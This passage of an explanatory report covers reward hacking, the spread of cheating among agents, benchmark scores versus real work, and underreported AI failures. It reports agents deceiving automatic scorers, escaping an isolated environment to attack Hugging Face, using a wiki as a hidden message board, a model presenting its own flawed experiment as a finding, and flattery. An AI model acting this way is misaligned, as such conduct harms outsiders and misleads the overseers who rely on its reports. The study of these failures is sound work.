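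None of these figures is a rate for ordinary work, where shortcuts may be rarer or harder to find. An agent might also behave better when it recognises a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

AI agents that cheat on a test can harm people outside it. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, many of them about how to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The proxy was only a benchmark score, but the agents had real tools and internet access.

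Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports staged experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. A developer who catches a cheat should therefore probably delete it from the shared record, not just mark it as wrong.

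### Benchmark scores in place of useful work

Developers and buyers often compare AI models by their benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for the highest score.

Epoch also gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and its staff graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2's average was 17 points higher than Astra's. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees.

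The score is the share of requirements on a checklist that the output meets. In an earlier round in October, the two leading models each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model with this score cannot necessarily do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a person still has to find and correct the remaining faults. One of the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It could not have made this mistake on a benchmark with fixed questions, because someone else would have designed the experiment.

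The index and the hand grades sometimes agree. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had equal average grades in October and were also close on the index, at 166 and 164. But a single number can hide differences even among benchmarks. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The hand grades are closer to what Epoch wants from an employee, but other employers want different things. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they judged it poor at software engineering. A buyer learns most by grading a model on the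 buyer's own tasks.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from its evaluation and now partly automates it. For the other tasks, Epoch's staff learned from the comparison which outputs a person still needed to check.

### Failures that stay out of the record

People can report only what they notice. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking and 81 of other unprompted problem behaviours, some of which may overlap. It also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be harmless but did not check by hand. METR expects about 6% of these labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. The dataset may therefore contain more unidentified problems than identified ones.

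Counts of public reports are hard to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 328 as flattery. Nobody has verified these complaints, and nobody knows how many times people used the systems without problems. Flattery is probably underreported, because people who enjoy it have no reason to complain.

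A fall in reports can also mean that failures have become harder to see. Suppose reviewers catch half of all crude cheats and 5% of subtle ones. If agents cheat 1,000 times and 900 of the cheats are crude, reviewers catch 455. If only 100 are crude and the rest are subtle, they catch 95. Reports drop by almost four fifths, although the agents cheat just as often.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This gives a reliable count of their use without a human or AI judge, but an agent that finds a different shortcut may still go unnoticed.

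Companies hold most of the evidence and decide how much of it to release. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which was unusually detailed. But OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals, so outsiders cannot check its explanation. In another case, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board while solving tasks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), the company seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September 2026.

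Even a company that publishes everything may not know why a proxy failed. OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, then reversed them all by restoring the old version. This stopped the flattery, but OpenAI could not tell from the reversal how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed. To find out, it would have to train versions that differed only in that signal and compare their behaviour.

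Obermeyer and colleagues had the patients' data, the algorithm's scores, and the later costs and illnesses, so they could keep the data fixed and change only the target. The difference between 14.1% and 26.7% was therefore due to the target. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial system. Without it, they can often show that a proxy has failed but have to guess at the cause.
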